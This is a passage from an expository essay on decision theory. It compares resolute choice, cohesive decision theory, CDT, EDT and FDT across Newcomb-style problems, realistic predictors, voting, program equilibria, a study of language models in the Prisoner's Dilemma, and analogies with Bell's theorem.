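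Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* applies to plans in general. Ulysses most wants to hear the Sirens and sail on, would next prefer to avoid them, and least wants to hear them and be wrecked. But he knows that once he hears them he will want to steer for the rocks. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, distinguishes three ways of handling such cases. A myopic chooser sets out to hear the Sirens and is wrecked. A sophisticated chooser predicts her change of mind and takes another route. A resolute chooser listens and sails on because that was the plan. She gives up *separability*, the requirement that you follow the rest of a plan only if you would choose it afresh now.

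Sophisticated choosers can also pay for a device that binds them, as Ulysses did with the mast, but it may be expensive. In a game of McClennen's that Yudkowsky discusses, one player moves first and can trust the other or guard against her. The second player sees this and then honours or exploits. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are

| | Second player honours | Second player exploits |
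|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First player guards | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Exploiting is always better for the second player, so the first player guards and each gets 2. If the second player buys a binding device for 0.2, the first player trusts her and she finishes with 2.8. If the first player already knows she is resolute, she gets the full 3. But her resolve doesn't help her if the first player doesn't know about it and guards, because she honours anyway and gets only 1.

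A causal theorist can object that this player is unlike Ulysses. His preferences change during the voyage, whereas she prefers to exploit throughout and wants to commit herself only to influence someone else. The same is true in Newcomb's problem, where you always prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. So the argument that resoluteness solves the problem of changing preferences doesn't directly apply to either case.

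Verbeek also doubts that success can justify resolute choice. He takes up the philosopher David Velleman's objection that if choosing a decision procedure is itself a practical choice, we need a decision procedure to make it, and whichever one we use begs the question. Verbeek concludes that success is relevant, but neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a procedure is rational.

### The toxin puzzle

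In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a case that tests whether a plan gives you a reason to act when the time comes. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Kavka ruled out hypnosis and side bets, so you can't bind yourself.

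If the million is worth 100 to you and the illness costs 10, the payoffs are

| | You had the intention | You didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 90 | −10 |
| Don't drink | 100 | 0 |

Not drinking is better by 10 in both columns. Kavka concluded that a rational person, knowing she won't drink, can't intend to, and so doesn't get the money. Gauthier thought she can intend to drink, because once she has sincerely formed the intention, the rational act is the best one compatible with it. On his view, she drinks the toxin and ends up with 90.

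UDT and FDT give the same answer as Gauthier if your intention at midnight depends on what you would actually do, because a policy of drinking is then worth 90 and a policy of not drinking is worth 0.

But it is hard to say what reason you have to drink in the afternoon. Plans usually give you reasons indirectly, because other people rely on them, you have already bought the ticket, or reconsidering takes time. None of this applies to the toxin. A defender of plans can fairly say that you have learned nothing since midnight that you hadn't foreseen, so you have no grounds for changing your mind. But you have already gained everything you can from the intention, and drinking now will only make you ill. People who find this decisive will reject resolute choice and FDT for the same reason, so although resolute choice may make FDT redundant here, it is no easier to believe.

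### Acting as you would have bound yourself to act

Gauthier's and McClennen's rules apply only if you have formed an intention or a plan. Under Meacham's rule, you should do whatever you would have bound yourself to do at the outset, even if you never considered the matter. He called this committal decision theory in the 2009 draft and later renamed it cohesive decision theory.

Let a strategy s assign an act to every decision problem you might face, and let P₀ and u₀ be your initial probabilities and utilities. The value of a strategy is

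Σ P₀(w : s) × u₀(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w. You find the best strategy and perform the act it assigns to your present problem. The colon is a placeholder. In the evidential version, P₀(w : s) is the probability of w given that you follow s. In the causal version, it is the probability that w would come about if you followed s.

This has the same form as the formula for UDT, with P₀(w : s) in place of M(f, H). Meacham's draft is dated three months before Dai's post. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a forum post that reproduces a discussion of these theories, explains UDT as doing what you would have precommitted to without any observations. In counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin, cohesive decision theory recommends paying, because that policy has the same expected value of $4,950.

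Cohesive decision theory also has the same kinds of drawback. Meacham admits that an agent following the evidential version leaves the visible $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent. He also describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but will probably drink if she goes. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10 to her, staying at home 6 and getting drunk −50, and she has a 70% chance of drinking if she goes. The expected value of going is then 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 50 = −32. But the best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go to the bar.

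It is also unclear which probabilities are the initial ones. Meacham mentions the first probabilities you ever had, those you ought to have with no evidence at all, and those of an ideal person in your situation. A defender of UDT has to answer the same question.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz keeps CDT as it is and changes the agent's preferences. If you care about your twin's sentence as much as your own, what matters to you is the total:

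| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 1 + 1 = 2 years | 10 + 0 = 10 years |
| You confess | 0 + 10 = 10 years | 5 + 5 = 10 years |

If q is the probability that the twin confesses, the expected total sentence is 2 + 8q years if you stay silent and 10 years if you confess. Silence is better unless you are certain the twin will confess, in which case the two are equal. Twins who follow CDT and care about each other therefore serve one year each, as FDT's followers would.

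Twins who care less about each other are less reliably silent. If the twin's years count half as much as yours, the expected weighted total is 1.5 + 8.5q years for silence and 5 + 2.5q for confession, where q is the probability that the twin confesses. Silence is then better only when q is below about 58%, so twins who each think the other is more likely than that to confess will both confess. Twins who follow FDT stay silent whatever they expected beforehand, even if they don't care about each other at all.

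Pride similarly helps protect a CDT agent from blackmail. If paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000, a CDT agent will refuse once defiance is worth more than $999,000 to her, and a blackmailer who can predict this will usually leave her alone. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others.

However, this agent and an FDT agent behave differently towards strangers. Suppose the other prisoner has no connection to the agent and is 90% likely to confess. A CDT agent who cares about the other prisoner as much as itself stays silent and serves 9.1 years on average, while a selfish FDT agent confesses and serves 4.5. The caring agent chooses correctly by its own values, because silence shortens the two prisoners' expected combined sentence from 10 years to 9.2. But caring equally about both prisoners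 would be a poor design for someone who wanted only to keep the agent out of prison.

Schwarz's agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks such problems practically never arise. One could give the agent a distaste for second boxes worth $1,001, but that would only write the desired choice into its preferences. With enough freedom to choose preferences, CDT can produce almost any behaviour. Yudkowsky gives the opposite example of a causal agent that values clear thinking so highly that it would refuse any sum to become a one-boxer. Changed preferences are a convincing substitute for a new theory only if there are other reasons to have them. There are obvious reasons to care about other people, and perhaps some to have pride.

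### "Commitment theory"

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) proposes that defenders of FDT stop presenting it as a decision theory. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself against a blackmailer who hasn't yet decided whether to target you, so Schmied argues that you should make one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Commitment theory would study how to make our future selves act irrationally when that benefits us, leaving decision theory to study which choices are rational.

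The essay applies this to Bomb. A person who has made the commitment takes the box with the bomb out of loyalty to her past self, without believing that this is the rational choice. Schmied considers this psychologically possible, though whether anyone could do it is an empirical question.

Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically beneficial, but a causal theorist needn't agree, because she would commit herself only where doing so could still affect a prediction. If the predictor in Bomb made her prediction before you committed yourself, your commitment did nothing to keep the bomb out of the box. Schmied answers that in practice nobody has been predicting people in enough detail for this to matter. That may be true, but it doesn't help with a case in which someone has. The commitment also leaves open how your choice is connected with a twin's, which Schmied treats as a separate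 question for theories such as CDT and EDT.

Schmied thinks this account ultimately fails, because nobody can explain why such choices are correct without making metaphysical claims, for instance about alternate realities. But it may persuade people who find FDT absurd. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai objects that it is too early to give up the word "rational", because nobody has ruled out a theory on which we should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replies that the proposal is meant to help in conversation, and that defenders of FDT shouldn't adopt it as their actual view.

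### What the newer theories still add

An agent that relies on precommitment has to anticipate a problem. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, and a CDT or EDT agent that has made no general commitment refuses to pay. Another concern, raised on LessWrong, is that self-modification is risky in AI systems, so it is safer to build one that has no incentive to rewrite itself. UDT and FDT avoid both problems with precommitment, but so does cohesive decision theory.

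The table below assumes that the chewing-gum gene influences people's commitments and strategies as well as their acts, and that the agent hasn't noticed a craving.

| | Newcomb, scan tomorrow | Newcomb, scan before birth | Chewing gum | Unforeseen mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with binding | One box | Both boxes | Chew | Refuse |
| EDT with binding | One box | One box | Don't chew | Refuse |
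| Cohesive, causal | One box | Both boxes | Chew | Pay |
| Cohesive, evidential | One box | One box | Don't chew | Pay |
| UDT and FDT | One box | One box | Chew | Pay |

Only UDT and FDT recommend both chewing the gum and taking one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor acted before you were born, so that commitment comes too late. Yudkowsky set out to combine these two verdicts. To get both, the newer theories rely on a dependence between computations that is neither causal nor merely evidential, and nobody has managed to define this dependence.

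Another difference arises if Omega replaces the coin with a fact of logic. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi, with odd counting as tails and even as heads, and the digit turns out to be odd. Schmied considers a similar case, in which the coin could never have landed the other way, and argues that MacAskill's global expected utility theory fails there because the other outcome no longer counts once you know the result.

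Cohesive decision theory also has trouble with the digit. If P₀ obeys ordinary probability theory, it assigns probability zero to an even digit, and paying is worth −$100. If UDT starts from probabilities that leave the digit open, as logical induction allows, paying is worth $4,950. But someone then has to decide how much mathematics to leave open. If too little is open, the agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay, but if too much is, it pays even when the bet is about the third decimal digit of pi, which it has known all along.

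## Finding real situations in which the verdict differs

The cases that separate UDT and FDT from older theories with commitments involve predictors that nobody has encountered. This matters little if the theories are meant as criteria of rational choice, but it matters a good deal if they are meant as procedures or designs.

Neal quotes several philosophers who doubt that anyone could face even the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation has all the features people naturally take the puzzle to have. Arif Ahmed called a version with a 90% accurate predictor "science-fictional" and said no real person would ever face it. José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life examples and argued in 2018 that none qualified. He challenged anyone who disagreed to describe a case fully and explain how a rational person could come to have the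 probabilities it requires.

### A predictor who uses ordinary statistics

Neal responds to the challenge by describing a predictor who has no unusual powers. People's habits differ from group to group, and it would be a strange coincidence if their choices in Newcomb's problem did not. So the predictor sorts people into categories and predicts each person's choice from how often people in that category take one box. The predictor might ask whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cm³. Those four questions give 16 categories.

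In Neal's simplest example there are only two:

| | Share of the population | Share who take one box |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 80% | 5% |
| Category B | 20% | 55% |

If the predictor expects two-boxing from everyone in A and one-boxing from everyone in B, he is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. Neal wants the two accuracies to be equal, so he has the predictor also expect one-boxing from a random 13.9% of the people in A. One-boxers in A make up 4% of the population, one-boxers in B 11% and two-boxers in A 76%, so the accuracies become

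one-boxers: (0.139 × 0.04 + 0.11) / 0.15 ≈ 0.77

two-boxers: (0.861 × 0.76) / 0.85 ≈ 0.77

At 77% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $770,000 under EDT and two-boxing $231,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing, while CDT recommends two-boxing at any accuracy. The two theories begin to disagree at 50.05%, well below 77%.

An example with three categories gives 70.7%. Another gives 94.1%. In that example, a tenth of the population belongs to a category where 40% take one box, and nobody outside that category does. Neal chose all these shares for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

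Measuring them would take some deceit, because what people say about a hypothetical choice is a poor guide to what they would do. Neal's predictor convinces a sample of people that they are facing the real problem, perhaps by bribing others to pose as past winners. If he can't achieve the accuracy he claimed, he tries a new sample with a lower figure, and repeats this until he can achieve the accuracy he claims. With 20 yes-or-no questions there would be more than a million categories, too many to sample one by one. But a statistical model that includes only pairwise relationships among the answers and the choice has only 231 numbers to estimate.

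There is a little evidence that Newcomb's problem could be staged with real people. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a fictitious MIT program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers in the session. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 if the program had predicted they would take only that box, or nothing if it had predicted they would take both. 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Since they picked the rule using the same 40 people, it would probably do worse on others. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

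### What the chooser must not know

EDT recommends one-boxing only if you also believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to you. As with the Scots and the English, it applies if you don't know your category, and you plausibly don't when the categories depend on things like brain volume or genes.

It may apply even if you do know your category. Neal calculates what someone should believe if she knows her category but has no idea how common one-boxing is in it. If the predictor is 70% accurate overall and the two categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, someone in the larger category should be 71.7% confident that the predictor is right about her, and someone in the smaller one should be 63.1% confident. EDT recommends one-boxing to both.

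Private thoughts are a bigger difficulty, because while deliberating you might come up with an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes and reasonably doubt that anyone who knew only your category could have foreseen it. Neal admits that whether anyone could set up a fully valid case is an empirical question, but he thinks it is enough that we can easily imagine one without magic or future technology.

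That seems to answer Mackie and most of Bermúdez's challenge. Ahmed may still be right that nobody will ever face the problem, since Neal also expects practical, ethical and financial obstacles to prevent it.

### One prediction for everyone

Neal thinks two-boxing is plainly right against this kind of predictor. To show why, he describes an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose you live in Toronto, and you know that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians would take one box, but not which.

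| | 80% would take one box | 20% would take one box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers receive | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxers receive | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If you begin by thinking the two columns equally likely and regard yourself as typical, then

P(80% take one box | you take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

so one-boxing is worth $800,000 under EDT and two-boxing $201,000. Yet whichever column is the true one, every two-boxer in Toronto leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. No one-boxer can ask a two-boxer "Why ain'cha rich?"

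The question makes sense again only if you combine many cities. One-boxers would then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. This is because most one-boxers would live in cities where the boxes are full, though taking one box doesn't move you to a different city.

Neal extends this reasoning to individual predictions based on categories. Your choice and the prediction are correlated because you have something in common with the people in the predictor's data, such as genes, schooling or a book you all read. You don't know which of these matter. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how they linked your choice to the prediction, you would see that you should take both boxes, just as you should smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Since this is true of every possible set of links, he concludes that you should take both boxes even if you don't know the links.

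The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument about a predictor who relies on a single gene. If you had a genetic test, you would take both boxes whatever the result, so he argued that you should also take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the two problems differ because your choice is evidence about what the box contains only before the test, so you can consistently choose differently in each.

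Ahmed's position is coherent, and a committed evidential theorist can keep it despite Neal's argument. The argument is harder to answer for people who want to smoke in the lesion case and also take one box. Neal describes a lesion that affects people's decision rules instead of their desires. Everyone enjoys smoking and knows that it is harmless, but people with the lesion tend to reason in ways that recommend it. The tickle defence doesn't work here because there is no special craving to notice. Neal would still smoke, and someone who agrees with him needs a reason to treat the Toronto case differently.

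FDT doesn't seem to supply a real situation in which its verdict differs from CDT's, because it apparently recommends two-boxing when a predictor relies only on the category a person belongs to. If the predictor were 77% accurate, FDT's followers would then average $231,000, the same as CDT's, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection would count equally against both theories.

Neal mentions another reading, in which FDT recommends one-boxing because the earlier participants in the predictor's data also had decision functions. He calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". Like Demski's story about the Scottish fairy tale, this reading requires your algorithm to be common enough to change what most people in your category do.

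### Near-perfect predictors and simulations

The best-known versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor who is almost never wrong. Neal argues that no one could use statistics to predict people that accurately. A chance memory, or a pencil that breaks during a calculation, can change what someone decides. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure a person's brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and the room she is in.

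Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a detailed enough simulation of you is conscious and has the same thoughts as you. So while you are deciding, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation.

This changes CDT's answer. If you are the person, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With a probability of 0.5 for each,

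U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

and CDT recommends one-boxing. The person and the simulation each count a gain of $499,500. Together these make $999,000, the full difference between both of them taking one box and both taking two.

The calculation assumes that the simulation cares how much money the person gets. If learning that you were a simulation would make you stop caring, only the possibility that you are the real person matters to you, and CDT recommends two-boxing. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the person's and it never knows that it is a simulation.

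It isn't clear that anyone could build such a predictor. Quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact state, and Neal suspects that even a very good simulation would sometimes choose differently from the person. Copying a program on a digital computer is easy, but he doesn't assume that the right choice for a program is also right for a human. For one thing, it is unclear whether two identical runs of a conscious program would be two minds or one.

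Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the argument to less accurate predictors. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, he fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, he simulates you and copies the simulation's choice. He is then right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about what probability you should assign to being the simulation. If you keep heads and tails equally likely and divide the probability of tails between the two versions of you, it is 1/4. If you treat all three possible versions of you (one after heads, two after tails) as equally likely, it is 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, because its expected payoff is higher by $249,250 in the first and by about $332,667 in the second.

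Cooper and colleagues also suggest that you might treat a prediction as a possible version of yourself even when nobody runs a simulation, because it will match whatever you do. They prove that if the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's policy, CDT combined with suitable beliefs of this kind permits the policy that would have been best in advance. These beliefs can be peculiar. In one example, a prisoner assigns a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation that her twin is running. When predictions jump as the policy changes, in some cases no reasonable beliefs make CDT permit the best policy.

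Under TDT and FDT, you influence both your act and the prediction, whereas in the simulation argument you influence only one of them and don't know which.

### What is left for functional decision theory

Many people find it obvious that they should take one box from a predictor who is right 99.99% of the time. If Neal is correct, this isn't a reason to prefer FDT to CDT, because CDT gives the same answer. CDT also gives what he considers the right answer against a predictor who uses statistics, so FDT would have no advantage in either case.

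A defender can reply that some predictors fall between statistics and conscious simulation. Neal grants that a model of you might be too detailed to count as statistics but not detailed enough to be conscious, and says it is hard to know whether such models exist. FDT would recommend one-boxing there if the model resembled your decision function closely enough, while CDT would recommend two-boxing. The defender could add that CDT should not need functionalism, or a simulation's affection for the person it copies, to give the right answer.

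Neal's case for simulation also relies on human thought being unpredictable. A short computer program may be much easier to predict, because someone who reads its code can sometimes prove what it will do without running it. Such a proof need not involve anything conscious, so the program has no reason to wonder whether it is a simulation. The case for needing FDT is therefore stronger for programs than for people.

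### The Prisoner's Dilemma between similar people

If David Lewis was right that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, real examples are common. In Neal's version, Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer and plan to flee the country separately. Each has arranged to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last moment, each can cancel that payment and pay herself $1,000 instead. They care only about money and will never meet again.

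Let p be Alice's probability, before she decides, that Sue will cooperate by leaving the payment alone. Suppose that this becomes p + δ if Alice cooperates and p − δ if she defects. Then

V(cooperate) = (p + δ) × $1,000,000

V(defect) = (p − δ) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and EDT recommends cooperating when δ is above 0.0005. If Alice starts at 50%, it is enough that cooperating raises this to slightly more than 50.05% and defecting lowers it to slightly less than 49.95%.

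Almost any sense of being alike would produce a shift that small. Neal calculates how much Alice would have to know about other people before her own choice stopped mattering as evidence. If she had seen about 1,000 similar embezzlers, half of whom cooperated, her own case would no longer shift her estimate enough to justify cooperating. With less experience than that, she should cooperate under EDT.

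Lewis treats Sue's choice as a prediction of Alice's, though perhaps not a very good one. Ahmed agrees that EDT and CDT conflict in this case, and argues that the tickle defence doesn't remove the conflict. If Alice and Sue deliberate in the same way, Alice can't find out what choice this leads to until she has finished deliberating herself.

Neal accepts that there is a conflict but compares the case to the impersonal problem. Sue's choice predicts what any other embezzler of their type would do just as well as it predicts what Alice would do. If you paired embezzlers from one population at random, the cooperators would end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors. Cooperators would do better only if there were several groups with different habits and each embezzler met someone from her own group, as animals often meet relatives. But Alice can't choose her group by cooperating, so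 Neal thinks she should defect. He suspects that people who dislike this conclusion are making a moral judgement about two characters who are assumed to have no morals.

Neither reading gives FDT a clear verdict, because Alice and Sue aren't exact copies. Real partners in crime also tend to have friends, reputations and consciences, which give them ordinary causal reasons to cooperate.

### Voting

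One person's vote almost never decides a large election, and voting takes time. Suppose there are 10 million voters, your vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the result, and your side's victory would be worth $100 to each of them. Your vote is then worth a thousandth of a cent if you care only about yourself, but $100 if you care equally about everyone. As Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan pointed out in 2007, unselfish people can therefore have a good reason to vote, and we don't need an unusual decision theory to explain it.

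The puzzle is why selfish people vote. Ahmed suggests that they may be following EDT and treating their own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people will vote too. Neal considers a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes. The referendum has nearly the same structure as his impersonal problem, apart from the tiny chance that your vote is decisive. EDT can recommend voting, while CDT recommends staying at home.

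Neal then changes the example so that EDT looks worse. You are tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. You support the liberal candidate. You think your decision to vote or not is a sign of what other conscientious people will do, and most of them support the conservative. Under EDT you should stay at home, because voting would be evidence that your candidate is more likely to lose. If voting took almost no effort, it could be the right choice under CDT and still the wrong one under EDT.

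The choice between these theories could therefore affect a decision that millions of people make, if many of them are as selfish as the example requires. It is harder to say what FDT adds, because its verdict depends on how many other voters' decisions come from the same algorithm as yours, which nobody knows. If conscientious people on both sides share a procedure for deciding whether to vote, FDT may also imply that the liberal should stay at home.

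### Programs that read one another

Computer programs can be exact copies of each other, and one can inspect another. Suppose you submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for you, and each player's program can read the other's code before it moves. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. You might submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

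If both players submit this program, both get 2 points. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so game theorists call the pair a *program equilibrium*.

A causal theorist can accept all this. Your submission causes the other program to cooperate or defect, so if you expect the other player to submit the program, CDT recommends submitting it too. This is like binding yourself before a prediction is made. FDT differs from CDT only if the program has to decide for itself once it is running. It then faces the twin Prisoner's Dilemma when it plays against an exact copy.

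Checking for identical code is also fragile, since one extra space would lead to defection. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied a less strict arrangement in which each player submits a policy that responds to a number showing how different the two policies are.

### Language models told how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models respond to such a number. This matters in practice because many of the agents companies now deploy run on the same few models. The researchers had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, where X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They collected ten responses for each setting.

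When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With the scores, the results were

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%; reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score, including 100% |
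| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most (70% of the time) at a score of 80%; never above that |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its choices throughout, with a slow rise in cooperation |

In many of their written explanations, the models calculate expected values, using the score b as the probability that the other agent will make the same choice and assuming that it will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better above 50%. When the researchers increased the reward for cooperation enough to lower this cutoff to 20% or less, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma nearly always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. The explanations rarely expressed concern for the other player's points. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations.

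Some other results make the models look less like careful evidential theorists. When the prompt described how *different* the agents were instead of how similar, Claude never cooperated, and Gemma did so only at a difference of 0%. The researchers also told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't be evidence about anyone's decisions. Gemini and Claude still responded to the score. DeepSeek and Gemma generally recognised it as noise, but when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

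Kundu and colleagues then calculated scores from the models' actual answers to sets of test questions. With scores based on moral questions, players averaged 1.73 points, compared with 1 for constant defection and 2 for constant cooperation. With scores based on a very hard academic exam, they averaged 1.02, because the models' answers differed so much that they nearly always defected.

The researchers acknowledge that none of this shows that cooperating is rational, since a causal theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever the score. Such a theorist can describe GPT 5.4 mini as the only model that got every answer right. The models learned from human writing, which includes arguments for both sides, so their agreement with one side isn't independent evidence for it. The researchers cite a finding by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that more capable models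 tend to favour EDT. That might mean that better reasoners recognise the strength of the evidential argument, or only that training has made more capable models respond differently.

The experiment also can't distinguish EDT from FDT, since both recommend cooperating with an exact copy. Two different models trained on much of the same text would be a better test. Their choices might match because they reason alike, or because the text gave them the same habits, as the gene gives people both the taste for gum and the abscess. EDT would recommend cooperating in either case if the match was close enough, but someone applying FDT would first have to decide why the choices matched.

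## Comparing the motivation with puzzles from physics

A puzzle can be worth studying even if nobody will meet it in daily life. Physicists argued for decades about a thought experiment with two distant particles, and it eventually led to an important discovery. Someone who works on Newcomb's problem might hope for something similar, so it helps to look at why the physicists succeeded.

### From a dispute about interpretation to a measurement

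In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen considered two particles that interact and then fly apart. Quantum theory gives such *entangled* particles a joint state, which doesn't fix what you will find when you measure either of them. But once you have measured one, you can predict with certainty the result of the matching measurement on the other. Einstein and his colleagues assumed that measuring one particle can't disturb the other at a distance, so they concluded that the second particle must have had a definite property all along, which quantum theory leaves out. For almost thirty years this looked like a dispute about interpretation, because nobody knew of an experiment for which the two sides would predict different results.

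John Bell found one in 1964. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, explains a later version of his result, called CHSH after its four authors, with boxes of marbles. Alice and Charlie are in different cities, and each has a box with a red button and a green one. Whichever button they press, the box releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1 and destroys the other marble. Suppose the numbers were on the marbles from the start. Call Alice's a₁ (red) and a₂ (green), and Charlie's b₁ and b₂. Then

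F = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − a₂b₂ = a₁(b₁ + b₂) + a₂(b₁ − b₂)

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so F is 2 or −2 for every pair of boxes and can't average more than 2. Nobody can see all four numbers in one pair, but over many pairs Alice and Charlie can estimate the average of each of the four products from the pairs where they pressed the relevant buttons, provided their choices are independent of the numbers inside.

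If the buttons are replaced with two kinds of measurement on entangled particles, quantum theory allows an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Experiments have broken Bell's limit many times. *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, by Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, cites a 2015 test with entangled photons that closed the loopholes in earlier tests. So at least one of the assumptions behind the limit is false. Either what happens to one particle can depend on what happens to the other in a way that nothing in their shared past explains, or the experimenters' choices are correlated with the state of the particles.

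Like the EPR puzzle of 1935, Newcomb's problem shows that two attractive principles can conflict. Bell could go further with the EPR puzzle because the rival assumptions led to different predictions, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers make the same predictions. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) points out that they can agree completely about what each of them is likely to receive. If somebody staged the game with thousands of players, the results would surprise neither side.

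The closest analogue to Bell's result would be a proof that principles two-boxers accept lead to advice they reject. An agreed judgement about that advice would have to replace the experiment, and people can refuse to share a judgement in a way that they can't refuse a measurement. Engineers who only want to design a machine can run an experiment, by building machines that follow different theories and counting the winnings. There may never be such an experiment for a criterion of rational choice, since the two sides already agree about what would happen.

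### Changing the future and determining it

The name "timeless decision theory" suggests a debt to physics. In 2008, two years before he published the theory, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about quantum physics that defended a "timeless" view of the world. One of them, *Timeless Control*, asks how anyone can control a future that the laws of physics already determine. It uses the *block universe*, in which all of space and time form a single four-dimensional structure and the future is as real as the past. Many people think special relativity supports this idea, because there is no universal "now" in relativity.

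Suppose a lamp is off at 7:00, you flip the switch at 7:01, and the lamp is on at 7:02. The lamp changed between 7:00 and 7:02, but its state at 7:02 did not change, because the lamp was never first off and then on at that moment. A single moment could change only within a second kind of time, whose own moments could change only within a third. So if controlling the future meant changing it, nobody could control anything, even if determinism were false. Yudkowsky concludes that to control a moment is to determine what happens in it. You can still make the future differ from what would have happened without you, as when you stop a rock that would otherwise have rolled to the bottom of a hill.

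Under determinism, the distant past leads to the lit lamp through your decision to flip the switch. People who think determinism makes choice pointless may be imagining that the past produces your choice and its outcome separately, in which case the outcome would be the same whatever you chose. Yudkowsky adds that when someone has rescued children from a fire, the rescue is as fixed as anything can be, yet nobody concludes that the rescuer had no control over it. It shouldn't trouble us that a future rescue is fixed either.

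This argument seems right, but a two-boxer can accept all of it. David Lewis held much the same view of time and took both boxes. In *Timeless Control*, causes still come before their effects, and nothing in the argument makes the contents of the box depend on your choice. TDT gets that dependence by adding a node for your computation, which doesn't require any view about time. Two calculators would give the same product even in Newton's universe, where time flows everywhere at the same rate.

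TDT depends even less on the physicist Julian Barbour's proposal that time is not a basic feature of the world. Quantum theory describes the universe with a function ψ(r, t), where r is the arrangement of all the particles and t is the time. Because the universe keeps expanding, no arrangement recurs, so r already identifies the moment and Barbour drops t. In *Timeless Physics*, Yudkowsky warns that the idea is unproven. He also recalls that he probably thought of the argument about changing the future before reading Barbour, while working on a decision theory for problems like Newcomb's. If Barbour were wrong, the TDT procedure would not have to change.

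The timeless view helps against one bad argument for two-boxing, that your choice can't matter to the box because nobody can change the past, since nobody can change the future either. *Can you control the past?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It describes two perfect software copies of you, light-years apart, that run deterministically on the same inputs. Whatever you write on your whiteboard also appears on the other one, and the essay says that you "control" both. This requires the software to be deterministic, but not the universe. A causal theorist will agree about what appears on the whiteboards but deny that you control the distant one, so the original disagreement remains.

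### Bets on the past and the laws

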